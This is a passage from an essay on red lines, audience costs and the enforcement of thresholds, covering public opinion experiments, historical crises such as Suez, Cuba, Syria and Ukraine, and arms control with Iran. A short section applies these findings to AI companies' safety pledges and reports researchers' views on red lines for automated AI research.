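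Real voters also hear about a crisis from journalists and politicians who have their own views of it. Trager and Vavreck acknowledge that this probably gives presidents less precise control over audience costs than the study's results imply.

A fall in approval also does not necessarily drive a leader from office. Trager and Vavreck discuss a study by Chiozza and Goemans, which found that democratic leaders who won wars could not expect to stay in office longer than those who lost them. This may be because leaders avoid the wars that would ruin them, or because foreign crises have little effect on elections. If crises have little effect, a 24-point fall in approval of the president's handling of one crisis could do him almost no harm.

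Trager and Vavreck's main experiments and Nomikos's placebo test used American respondents. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) instead estimates audience costs for 125 countries from records of disputes between states. Its estimates are the audience costs that best fit what the countries did, under a model in which leaders anticipate the penalty. This avoids hypothetical questions, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the model describes leaders' behavior.

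Even a large, well-measured penalty makes a threat more credible only if the target knows about it. A foreign government would have to follow American opinion closely enough to see that the president could not easily back down.

### Would anyone punish an AI company?

The respondents in these experiments were judging presidents, so anything they imply about AI companies is an analogy.

The result on wording is the most likely to apply to AI developers. If a developer promises not to release any model that fails a named test, critics can hold it to that specific commitment. A vaguer promise, such as to take severe risks seriously, lets the developer claim it complied whatever it releases.

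Nomikos's account gives less reason to hope that public opinion will keep developers to their word. If customers judge a company by results, they will probably forgive it for dropping a safety pledge to release a model they like, and investors may be pleased. The company would then face a penalty only after an accident, too late to prevent it. Employees who joined because of the pledge might react more like voters who care about consistency, and a company that can't easily replace them would have to take notice.

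### What AI researchers think of red lines

A red line on AI would bind researchers at the leading developers, among others, and some of them have given their views on the idea. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025: seven who worked at frontier AI companies, four who had previously done so, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. The interviews mainly covered the automation of AI research, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which might then improve themselves faster than people could follow.

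Twenty of the 25 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about whether to draw a red line, which the interviewers defined as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even those who favoured a red line saw difficulties with it.

Field and colleagues' interviews are more useful for the objections they contain than as evidence of how opinion divides among AI researchers generally, for which the sample is too small and selective. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts and referrals. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the transcripts by position on red lines.

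One forecasting researcher objected that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk of runaway improvement. For example, participants suggested watching for an AI that writes 10,000 lines of correct code, one that works on its own for 40 hours, and one that makes researchers ten times as productive. A tester could check each of these milestones, but a system might reach all of them without setting off runaway improvement.

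Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a line. A researcher at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify their compliance, and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Secrecy would make enforcement even harder, because customers and voters cannot punish a company for crossing a line if they never find out. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Companies would not want to help their competitors, and they might gain more by using scarce computing power for their own research.

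The remaining objection was that a line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. A researcher at a frontier company thought that AI might reach a threshold such as automated research and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A government that had promised a severe response would then be in Sagan's commitment trap.

A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule can't be adjusted to circumstances, but for the same reason nobody can negotiate an exception. Schelling valued commitments for much the same inflexibility.

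Almost all participants favoured greater transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and to let outsiders see more of the models they use internally. One argued for mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology develops.

Reporting would help with detection, but it commits nobody to a response. A government therefore doesn't have to enforce a badly chosen line, but a company that files a worrying report also has no particular reason to expect action.

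## What the historical record shows after a line goes unenforced

Governments often defend the use of force by arguing that backing down would invite new challenges. In 1950, Harry Truman justified fighting in Korea by warning that doing nothing would encourage aggressors elsewhere. Schelling largely agreed with this reasoning. Later scholars searched archives and records of past disputes to find out whether rivals do take backing down as a reason to issue new challenges, and they disagree.

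### Evidence that rivals judge present power and interests

Britain and France gave way to Hitler several times before the Second World War, most famously at Munich in 1938, when they let him take part of Czechoslovakia. If Truman was right, German leaders should have believed British and French threats less after each retreat. The political scientist Daryl Press studied German decision-making in these crises and found no such pattern. He argues that German leaders believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany.

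Hitler's remark in 1939 that his enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich is awkward for Press's argument. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, an opinion piece that takes Press's side, acknowledges the remark but argues that Hitler and his generals based much of their reasoning on the military balance.

Press reached the same conclusion about American and British officials in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, then let the deadline pass. Press found no sign that this led the officials to discount his later threats. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press also writes that leaders take care to keep their own commitments but ignore whether their adversaries keep theirs.

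Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological explanation in a 1996 book, arguing that people attribute an adversary's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. A rival that stands firm therefore seems resolute by nature, while one that backs down seems to have had no choice, so it doesn't gain a reputation for weakness.

### Evidence that backing down invites challenges

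*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) tests statistically whether countries that had recently backed down were more often the targets of disputes. It uses a database of 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, it records whether one started a dispute with the other.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force. They left out compromises and stalemates because observers could read them either way, and defeats in battle because a country that fights a stronger enemy and loses may still have shown resolve. Each retreat got its full weight in the following year, and they reduced that weight by a tenth every year after that. They controlled for military strength, alliances, distance and democracy, and also for the number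 of disputes the country had been in, because a country that gets into many disputes will both yield more often and face more challenges.

| Countries compared | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, ignoring challenges from the country it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, against not in ten years (new territorial disputes only) | More than 15 times as likely |
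| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely |

Bystanders apparently draw lessons from a retreat, though weaker ones than the country that forced it. The lessons also depend on the subject of the dispute, since yielding over something other than territory had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial disputes. The benefit of a victory is less certain than the harm of a retreat, because it appears only when the analysis controls for how many disputes a country has been in.

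Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a new leader inherits the old one's reputation. Danielle Lupton, who studied how Soviet leaders judged Eisenhower and Kennedy, argues that leaders also earn reputations of their own, largely through what they say and do early in office. Frank Harvey and John Mitton similarly argue that the United States' earlier interventions made its later threats more believable.

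### Why the two sides disagree

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press looked for the effects of reputation too late, because a country's past conduct shapes what others believe about its interests before a crisis starts. During the crisis, leaders may say that an opponent cares little about some territory without mentioning the earlier retreat that led them to think so. In the inequality V + A > E, an ignored crossing mainly lowers observers' estimate of V, the value the declarer places on stopping a violation.

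Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 after its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over colonial questions but not fight. Argentine officials discussed these precedents before the invasion, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis would find no direct evidence that reputation had mattered. The foreign minister's inference was wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

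This is a good reply to Press, but it makes the effect of reputation harder to test in the archives. When leaders mention an opponent's past, that counts as evidence that reputation matters, but leaders who don't mention it may have already taken it into account.

In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accepts that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but rejects the claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The results on territory partly support this view, because they suggest that a retreat matters most when the next dispute resembles the last.

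Both bodies of evidence also suffer from selection effects, which arise when the cases available for study are not typical. Press could study only crises that took place. If a state's record had frightened off every challenger, there would be no crisis and no documents to read. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study, the difficulty is that states do not back down at random. A government weakened by a split cabinet or an empty treasury may yield one year and be challenged again the next because it is still weak, whether or not anyone remembers the first retreat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found an effect when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, but that comparison removes only lasting differences between countries, not a temporary weakness.

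There may also be a bias in the other direction. Governments probably back down where they expect it to do the least harm, so the average retreat may look less harmful than one over a vital interest would be.

### Leaders who did not follow through

Selection also makes audience costs hard to observe, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty seldom make empty threats. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* notes that some researchers have therefore called these costs the "dark matter" of political science.

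Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, thought this argument went too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out public threats and historians can study what happens next. They surveyed crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state, and chose those that seemed most favourable to the theory. They found no clear case of what would have been the most convincing evidence, a public that opposed force before the threat and then punished its leader for not using it.

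The clearest threat that Britain and France failed to carry through was the Suez ultimatum of October 1956. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, they secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt to give themselves a pretext to intervene. They then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and told Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within a week after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit.

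British voters did not seem to mind the retreat. At the start of November, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% approved, but after the ceasefire 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January because of ill health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. The French prime minister's ratings rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

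One objection is that Britain did use some force and stopped only under pressure from an ally. Snyder and Borghard answer that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum, and that under audience-cost theory a failed show of force should increase the penalty. But voters who had watched Washington force Eden to stop had a reason to excuse him that participants in the standard experiment do not have.

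Jimmy Carter suffered politically after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. By January, 58% of Americans wanted stronger action. In April he warned that military action was the only remaining step if sanctions failed, and a week later he sent a rescue mission but had to abort it. He made no further attempt to use force and lost the election that autumn. But the public had turned hawkish before he made the threat, and Snyder and Borghard found nobody complaining that he had failed to keep his word, although no poll asked about it directly. His warnings not to harm the hostages or put them on trial seem to have worked, which fits Schelling's view that it is easier to deter an action than to reverse one.

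India's 1962 war with China seems to fit the theory better. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his uncompromising letters to Beijing about the disputed border, and the public anger that followed left him little room to compromise. Snyder and Borghard reply that Indians were angry at what they saw as Chinese aggression, and that Nehru was already determined to take a hard line.

The best evidence of audience costs in Snyder and Borghard's four main cases comes from Kennedy's private remarks during the Cuban missile crisis. He had warned Moscow in September 1962 not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. In October, after learning that it had, he told his advisers he should have said that the United States didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. He may have been thinking of foreign audiences as much as voters. He agreed with his brother Robert that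 he would have been impeached if he had not acted, but Snyder and Borghard attribute that pressure to a public that was already hawkish about Cuba. They also found little sign that Khrushchev backed down because he understood Kennedy's political difficulties.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he studied great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He reasoned that audience costs could matter only if the other side understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down. He concluded that audience costs had not played a crucial part in any of these crises, partly because leaders avoided committing themselves and partly because opponents paid little attention when they did. Slantchev objected that some of this criticism addressed claims that are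 not part of the theory, which does not address whether democracies can generate these costs more easily than other governments.

### Why the cases and the experiments disagree

Respondents in the survey experiments clearly disapproved of presidents who broke their threats. The historical studies find little such disapproval, partly because an experiment puts the broken threat directly in front of the respondent, whereas real voters read about it among other news and hear the leader's explanation. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank greatly when the president could point to new information that justified backing down.

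Real threats also tend to be vaguer. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied crises across the twentieth century and found no case in which a threat created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders usually left themselves a way out, such as claiming that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about.

But leaders may hedge because they fear being caught breaking a clear promise. If so, the rarity of clear threats is partly evidence for audience costs. Suez shows that voters can forgive a broken ultimatum when they never wanted a war, but it doesn't show how voters would have reacted if a leader who avoided making a threat for fear of punishment had made one and broken it.

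*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* models how leaders anticipate audience costs, the penalty they face at home for backing down. It estimates that countries with higher audience costs start more disputes, because opponents expect them to stand firm. Higher costs would still produce more peace worldwide, since they also discourage opponents from starting disputes. A free press is one factor in the size of these costs, which makes sense if voters can punish a leader for backing down only once they learn of it.

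### The eleven red lines of the Cuban missile crisis

These studies mostly treat backing down as the final outcome. Altman, whose work on weaknesses in red lines is discussed in Section 2, looked instead at the days immediately after a violation. He used declassified documents to trace eleven red lines in the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that a violation opens a short "window of credibility", during which the violator fears retaliation and the declarer can trade restraint for concessions.

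Speed matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a violator sees a 40% chance of a strike that would do 20 units of damage. It should be willing to give up anything worth less than 8 units to avoid the strike. If a month passes without a strike and the violator now sees only a 10% chance of one, that limit falls to 2 units. The violator also needs assurance that the strike won't come anyway if it makes the concession.

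Kennedy's statement of 4 September 1962 listed several things that would raise "the gravest issues", including offensive missiles and an organised Soviet combat force in Cuba. The Soviet Union sent both. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade rather than bombing the missile sites, and demanded that Moscow remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

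Most of the roughly 41,000 Soviet troops eventually left too, but Altman attributes this more to Moscow's worsening relations with Fidel Castro than to American threats. The United States thus got a valuable concession for one unpunished violation during the crisis and very little for another.

Fear of retaliation also seems to have mattered on 27 October, when a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to respond to such a shootdown by attacking the battery responsible, but he held back. That evening his brother warned the Soviet ambassador that further shooting could bring a military response, and Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles. Khrushchev's son describes the shootdown as important to that decision, though Khrushchev himself emphasized it less in his memoirs.

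Altman acknowledges that American brinkmanship and the concession over Turkey also contributed to the Soviet withdrawal, so the window was only one cause. The evidence comes from a single crisis in which both leaders feared nuclear war, and a violator facing a milder punishment might wait for the danger to pass.

He also finds that declarers often do best by stating clearly what they forbid while leaving the consequences vague. He cites data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000, in which 74% of threats were specific about their demands but only 47% about the consequences. Threats with specific demands also succeeded more often. This supports setting clear limits, but the 47% figure measures only how often governments specified the consequences, not whether vagueness helped.

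A regulator could use a window of this kind. If it finds that a developer has released a model that breaks a legal limit, it may be reluctant to order a popular product off the market. But the company will not know this in the first weeks, and might accept outside testing or new safeguards to avoid a ban. If regulators often made such bargains, however, companies would learn that they could cross the limit first and negotiate afterwards.

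### Syria, 2012 to 2018

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, Barack Obama said that his red line would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He did not define the limit precisely or explain what he would do if it were crossed, saying only that this would change his calculus.

A year later, on 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The American government estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people. The United States, Britain and France prepared to strike, but on 29 August the House of Commons voted against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to use force but would first ask Congress to approve it. France was unwilling to act alone.

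Congress never held a decisive vote. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by giving up his chemical weapons, and Russia quickly turned the remark into a proposal. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. The last of that stockpile left the country in June 2014.

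The attacks continued. Removing the declared stockpile did little to restrict chlorine, which has many civilian uses, and government forces used it in attacks. In April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, and killed more than 80 people. Donald Trump responded within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at the air base used for the attack. After another deadly attack, at Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

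In *Syria*, Tertrais (2018) argues that Obama squandered his credibility. He thinks the retreat restored Assad's political legitimacy, left the opposition feeling abandoned, helped the Islamic State to grow and made the Gulf states doubt American protection. He reports that some analysts and politicians, including former French president François Hollande's team, believe it encouraged Vladimir Putin to act in Ukraine. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) argue more narrowly that, whether or not the policy was wise, Washington bungled its execution and needlessly harmed relations with France.

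On the other reading, Obama traded the strike for something more valuable. A limited bombing campaign would have punished Assad but left him with most of his chemical weapons, whereas the agreement removed the whole declared stockpile. The deal also fits Altman's account, because Syria and Russia made the offer while an American attack still seemed possible. Harvey and Mitton think past American interventions made the threat believable enough to produce the deal. If Obama had lost all credibility, Assad would have had little reason to give up anything.

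The later attacks show that this success was limited, since Syria had either kept some sarin or made more, and the agreement did not stop it from using chlorine. But Tertrais himself thinks Assad would probably have used much more sarin if Western governments had not taken up the issue.

The wider damage is harder to establish. Russia had strong reasons to seize Crimea in 2014, and Press's theory would predict the same decision even without the American retreat in Syria. A strike also might not have strengthened America's reputation. *Dovish Reputation Theory* finds that backing down hurts a state's reputation for resolve, but that fighting can hurt it just as much if signs of war-weariness follow. Such signs were a serious possibility in the United States after a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

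The agreement probably dealt with the stockpile better than bombing would have, but it was a poor way to prevent further attacks. The same bargain could not be repeated after 2014 because no large declared arsenal was left to trade.

Even a French president who wanted to enforce the line found it hard. In May 2017 Emmanuel Macron promised an immediate response to any use of chemical weapons. By March 2018, after new reports of chlorine attacks, his office spoke of proven use that killed civilians, and of acting with the Americans. Tertrais explains that chlorine causes some of the same symptoms as ordinary explosions and that attacks launched from the ground are hard to trace. He still favoured a military response once there was enough proof. The allies struck Syria the following month, but by then Macron had narrowed a limit that originally covered any use.

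### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has repeatedly warned against Western support for Ukraine, sometimes with nuclear threats. Western governments still supplied tanks, F-16 aircraft and longer-range missiles, and Ukraine used Western equipment inside Russia. Russia did not respond by using a nuclear weapon or openly attacking a NATO country. Some commentators and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, concluded that the warnings were bluffs and that Western caution was seriously harming Ukraine.

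DePetris (2024) disagrees in *The claim that Russia doesn't possess any solid red lines*, an article in The Nation. He is a fellow at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. He accepts that Putin's nuclear threats had so far been only "saber-rattling", but argues that it would be irresponsible to assume that letting Ukraine fire Western missiles at targets deep inside Russia carried no risk of escalation.

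Joe Biden allowed such strikes in November 2024. Russia then broadened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. This response was much milder than Russia's earlier warnings had implied.

The case is hard to interpret because many of the supposed red lines were vague, and some were Western guesses about what Russia would not tolerate. Western governments also increased their support in small steps, which made each one harder for Russia to punish severely. They presumably chose the steps they thought least likely to provoke a war with NATO. Russia's failure to enforce the lines they crossed is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a step they avoided, such as sending their own troops into combat.

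## What happened to thresholds in arms control treaties and nuclear diplomacy

The red lines over Syria and Ukraine came mainly from leaders' statements. A treaty puts the limit in writing and often sets up an organisation to check compliance, which leaves less to argue about, but somebody still has to act on a violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He thought his contemporaries worried too much about how to catch a violator and too little about what to do next.

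### From detection to response

As Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, detection alone does not deter cheating. A government will still cheat if it expects the gains to outweigh the consequences.

Let p be the probability that others detect a violation, and r the probability that they respond once they have. A violator who escapes a response gains G, and one who meets a response gains nothing and loses L. Cheating is a bad bet only if

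p × r × L > (1 − p × r) × G

Suppose inspectors catch 90% of violations but governments respond to only 30% of those. L must then be more than 2.7 times G. Perfect inspection would lower the required ratio only to 2.3, whereas doubling the chance of a response to 60% would lower it to 0.85.

Some responses are too mild to deter even if they are certain. An injured state may do no more than resume the weapons tests it had given up, which Iklé called a restorative measure. The violator then loses nothing by trying (L is zero). Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's summary of the cheater's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured side has to threaten to leave the violator worse off than before the treaty, which means paying for more weapons and accepting a more dangerous rivalry. Iklé doubted that public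 outrage would last long enough to sustain such a response.

Most cases since then have begun with a suspicion. An authority may then formally find a violation and refer it to a body that can punish the violator. That body must decide how to respond.

| Case | Suspicion | Formal finding | Referral | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | 1992 | April 1993 | UN Security Council, April 1993 | No sanctions; a bargain with Washington in 1994 |
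| Iran's secret enrichment | 2002 | September 2005 | Security Council, February 2006 | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Russia's banned missile | Raised with Moscow in 2013 | July 2014 | None; talks between the two governments | The United States left the treaty in August 2019 |
| Iran's undeclared nuclear material | From 2019 | June 2025 | Security Council, September 2026 | None from the Council by early December 2026 |

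The authority that judges suspected violations can take years to make a finding because it has other interests to protect. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations for fear of endangering negotiations. A government may also wait because it is unsure of its evidence, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason is decisive.

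The other common obstacle is the permanent members' veto in the Security Council. Even when nobody uses it, states have little reason to punish a violation that does not threaten them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq. Many states also distrusted American evidence after Washington had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union was using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, or that a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant it had bombed was making weapons. Roberts suspected that some found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join sanctions. He wrote this two years before the invasion of Iraq, which gave them a much stronger reason to doubt American evidence.

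### Where to draw a nuclear line

A threshold is easier to enforce if it leaves time to respond. The earliest possible nuclear threshold is a ban on enrichment and on reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both can produce material for a bomb, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans neither, and countries such as Japan use them for civilian fuel. So a government that wants to stop one country from enriching has to explain why others may.

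A threshold can limit the level of enrichment. In September 1984 Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan's president not to enrich uranium above 5%. Pakistan exceeded that limit within a few years, but the United States needed its help to arm the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union. Congress had made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush kept certifying this through 1989, but Bush stopped in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. By then the evidence against Pakistan had grown stronger, but E, what the United States stood to lose by acting on it, had also fallen.

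A later line forbids a state from holding enough material for one weapon. The IAEA's planning figure for this amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), a report by the American advocacy group JINSA, gives about 16 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains a little over half as much uranium-235. A stockpile can therefore cross JINSA's line without reaching the IAEA's. Hymans and Gratias add that Netanyahu treats having enough material for a bomb as practically equivalent to having one. That may exaggerate the danger from a state that has the material but cannot design a working weapon.

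Assembling a nuclear weapon is closer than enriching uranium to what everyone fears, but it is easier to hide, as Netanyahu said of the detonator. Coe and Vaynman add in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the work is quick and easy to disguise as testing of conventional explosives.

The remaining possible threshold is a test explosion. India carried one out in May 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India claimed the test was peaceful, and it could point to the superpowers' own programmes for using nuclear explosions in engineering. It had not signed the NPT, so it had broken no treaty limit on testing, and its promise about the reactor was imprecise enough to dispute. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the United States reacted mildly. When India tested again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most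 of them within about three years.

Israel avoided crossing the nuclear threshold by agreeing with Washington on what would count as crossing it. It had promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 American officials asked what this meant, and Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, suggested that an untested and unannounced weapon did not count as introduced. Historians believe that Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding on much the same terms the following year. Washington then stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT.

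Even a nuclear test can be hard to prove if nobody wants to prove it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence officials thought it was one, and suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, but a White House panel concluded that it probably was not a nuclear explosion. South Africa had abandoned a planned test in 1977 after satellites found the site and both superpowers objected, but it went on to build six bombs without a confirmed test.

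### Sanctions that succeed out of sight

India's first test had a larger effect on what other countries could do. In 1976 and 1977, Congress passed laws cutting off aid to states that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology. Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* that American sanctions prevented more nuclear programmes than their visible record suggests. He thinks they work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. Congress can make the threat credible by passing a law, or the government can by sanctioning somebody.

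Such successes are hard to observe because a government deterred by the threat of sanctions never has them imposed. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb. Seven depend on the United States, expect sanctions, and quietly drop the idea. The other three depend on it very little, go ahead, and continue after Washington sanctions them. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will count three failures and miss the seven programmes that the threat stopped.

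Miller supports this account with a statistical analysis and case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran. In a scholarly roundtable on the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly found his case for sanctions convincing. One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, objected that exporters tightened their controls on nuclear technology in the same years, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to separate from that of export controls. Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which restrained its own friends while the United States restrained its allies. If Coe is right, American sanctions might have achieved less had the Soviet Union been willing to supply the countries that the United States threatened.

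### Iran, from 2012 to the end of 2026

By 2012 Iran did little business with the United States, so American sanctions alone had limited force. The European Union's oil embargo that year greatly increased the pressure. Netanyahu also set his red line that year, which analysts took to mean roughly 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran turned part of its stock into reactor fuel and stayed below that amount. It also installed more centrifuges, which would let it enrich faster if it later chose to cross the line. Lebovic thinks early policy towards Iran focused too much on finding such a line.

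Iran's July 2015 agreement with six powers and the EU covered several steps toward a bomb. American officials estimated that it would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one weapon from two or three months to about a year.

| Subject | Limit in the 2015 deal | What Iran did later |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% for 15 years | Up to 60%, from April 2021 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg for 15 years | More than 9,000 kg by June 2025 |
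| Enrichment at Fordo, the plant under a mountain | None for 15 years | Resumed in November 2019 |

The deal also had an unusual enforcement mechanism called snapback. A participant could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to perform its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

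Snapback dealt with the danger of cheating by Iran, but the United States left the deal first. Iran had twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and had corrected the excess. Inspectors otherwise found it within the main limits when Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Compliance therefore no longer assured Iran of relief from those sanctions. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits one at a time, announcing most of the steps in advance.

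Britain, France and Germany did not use snapback, which would have restored UN sanctions, because each step Iran took was too small to justify ending what remained of the deal. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. The Biden administration drew vaguer lines, which did not specify how much enrichment the United States would tolerate. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch" and his envoy's warning against advances that came "too close for comfort".

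According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, the possibility that Iran might advance its nuclear programme at first discouraged the United States from responding more strongly to attacks by Iran's allied militias. As Iran's other forces weakened during 2024, its leaders came to see the programme as more important for protection, but also as a reason for others to attack. The article argues that they quietly advanced their work on a weapon while trying to lower tensions. However, the IAEA said before the June 2025 war that it had "no indication" of a systematic programme to build one, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

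Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, includes a chronology of what followed. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel bombed nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

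Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October, so they could not keep threatening to use it for much longer. The old sanctions returned on 28 September, although Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. Iran had agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September but declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium.

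Bombing the plants made it much harder to learn what Iran still had. The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough in theory for about ten bombs. CNA reported that by November 2025 inspectors had visited some other sites but not the bombed plants at Fordo and Natanz. After a second war began on 28 February 2026, inspectors had even less access. In November 2026 they could report only a September visit to the Bushehr power station, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

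IAEA inspectors have never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. The IAEA can no longer say that Iran has not diverted uranium to a weapon, though none of this proves that it has.

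Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the IAEA board demanded access to Iran's nuclear facilities and information about its stockpile. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to the same month, but the IAEA's chronology and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* date it to June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. In 2006 the same kind of referral led to sanctions within the year.

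Iran blames the attacks for the loss of information. Its ambassador told the board that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its sites, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. On 29 November, its nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). In early December, the Savage Minds newsletter article *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reported that Iran also refused nuclear talks until the war formally ended.

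### The INF Treaty

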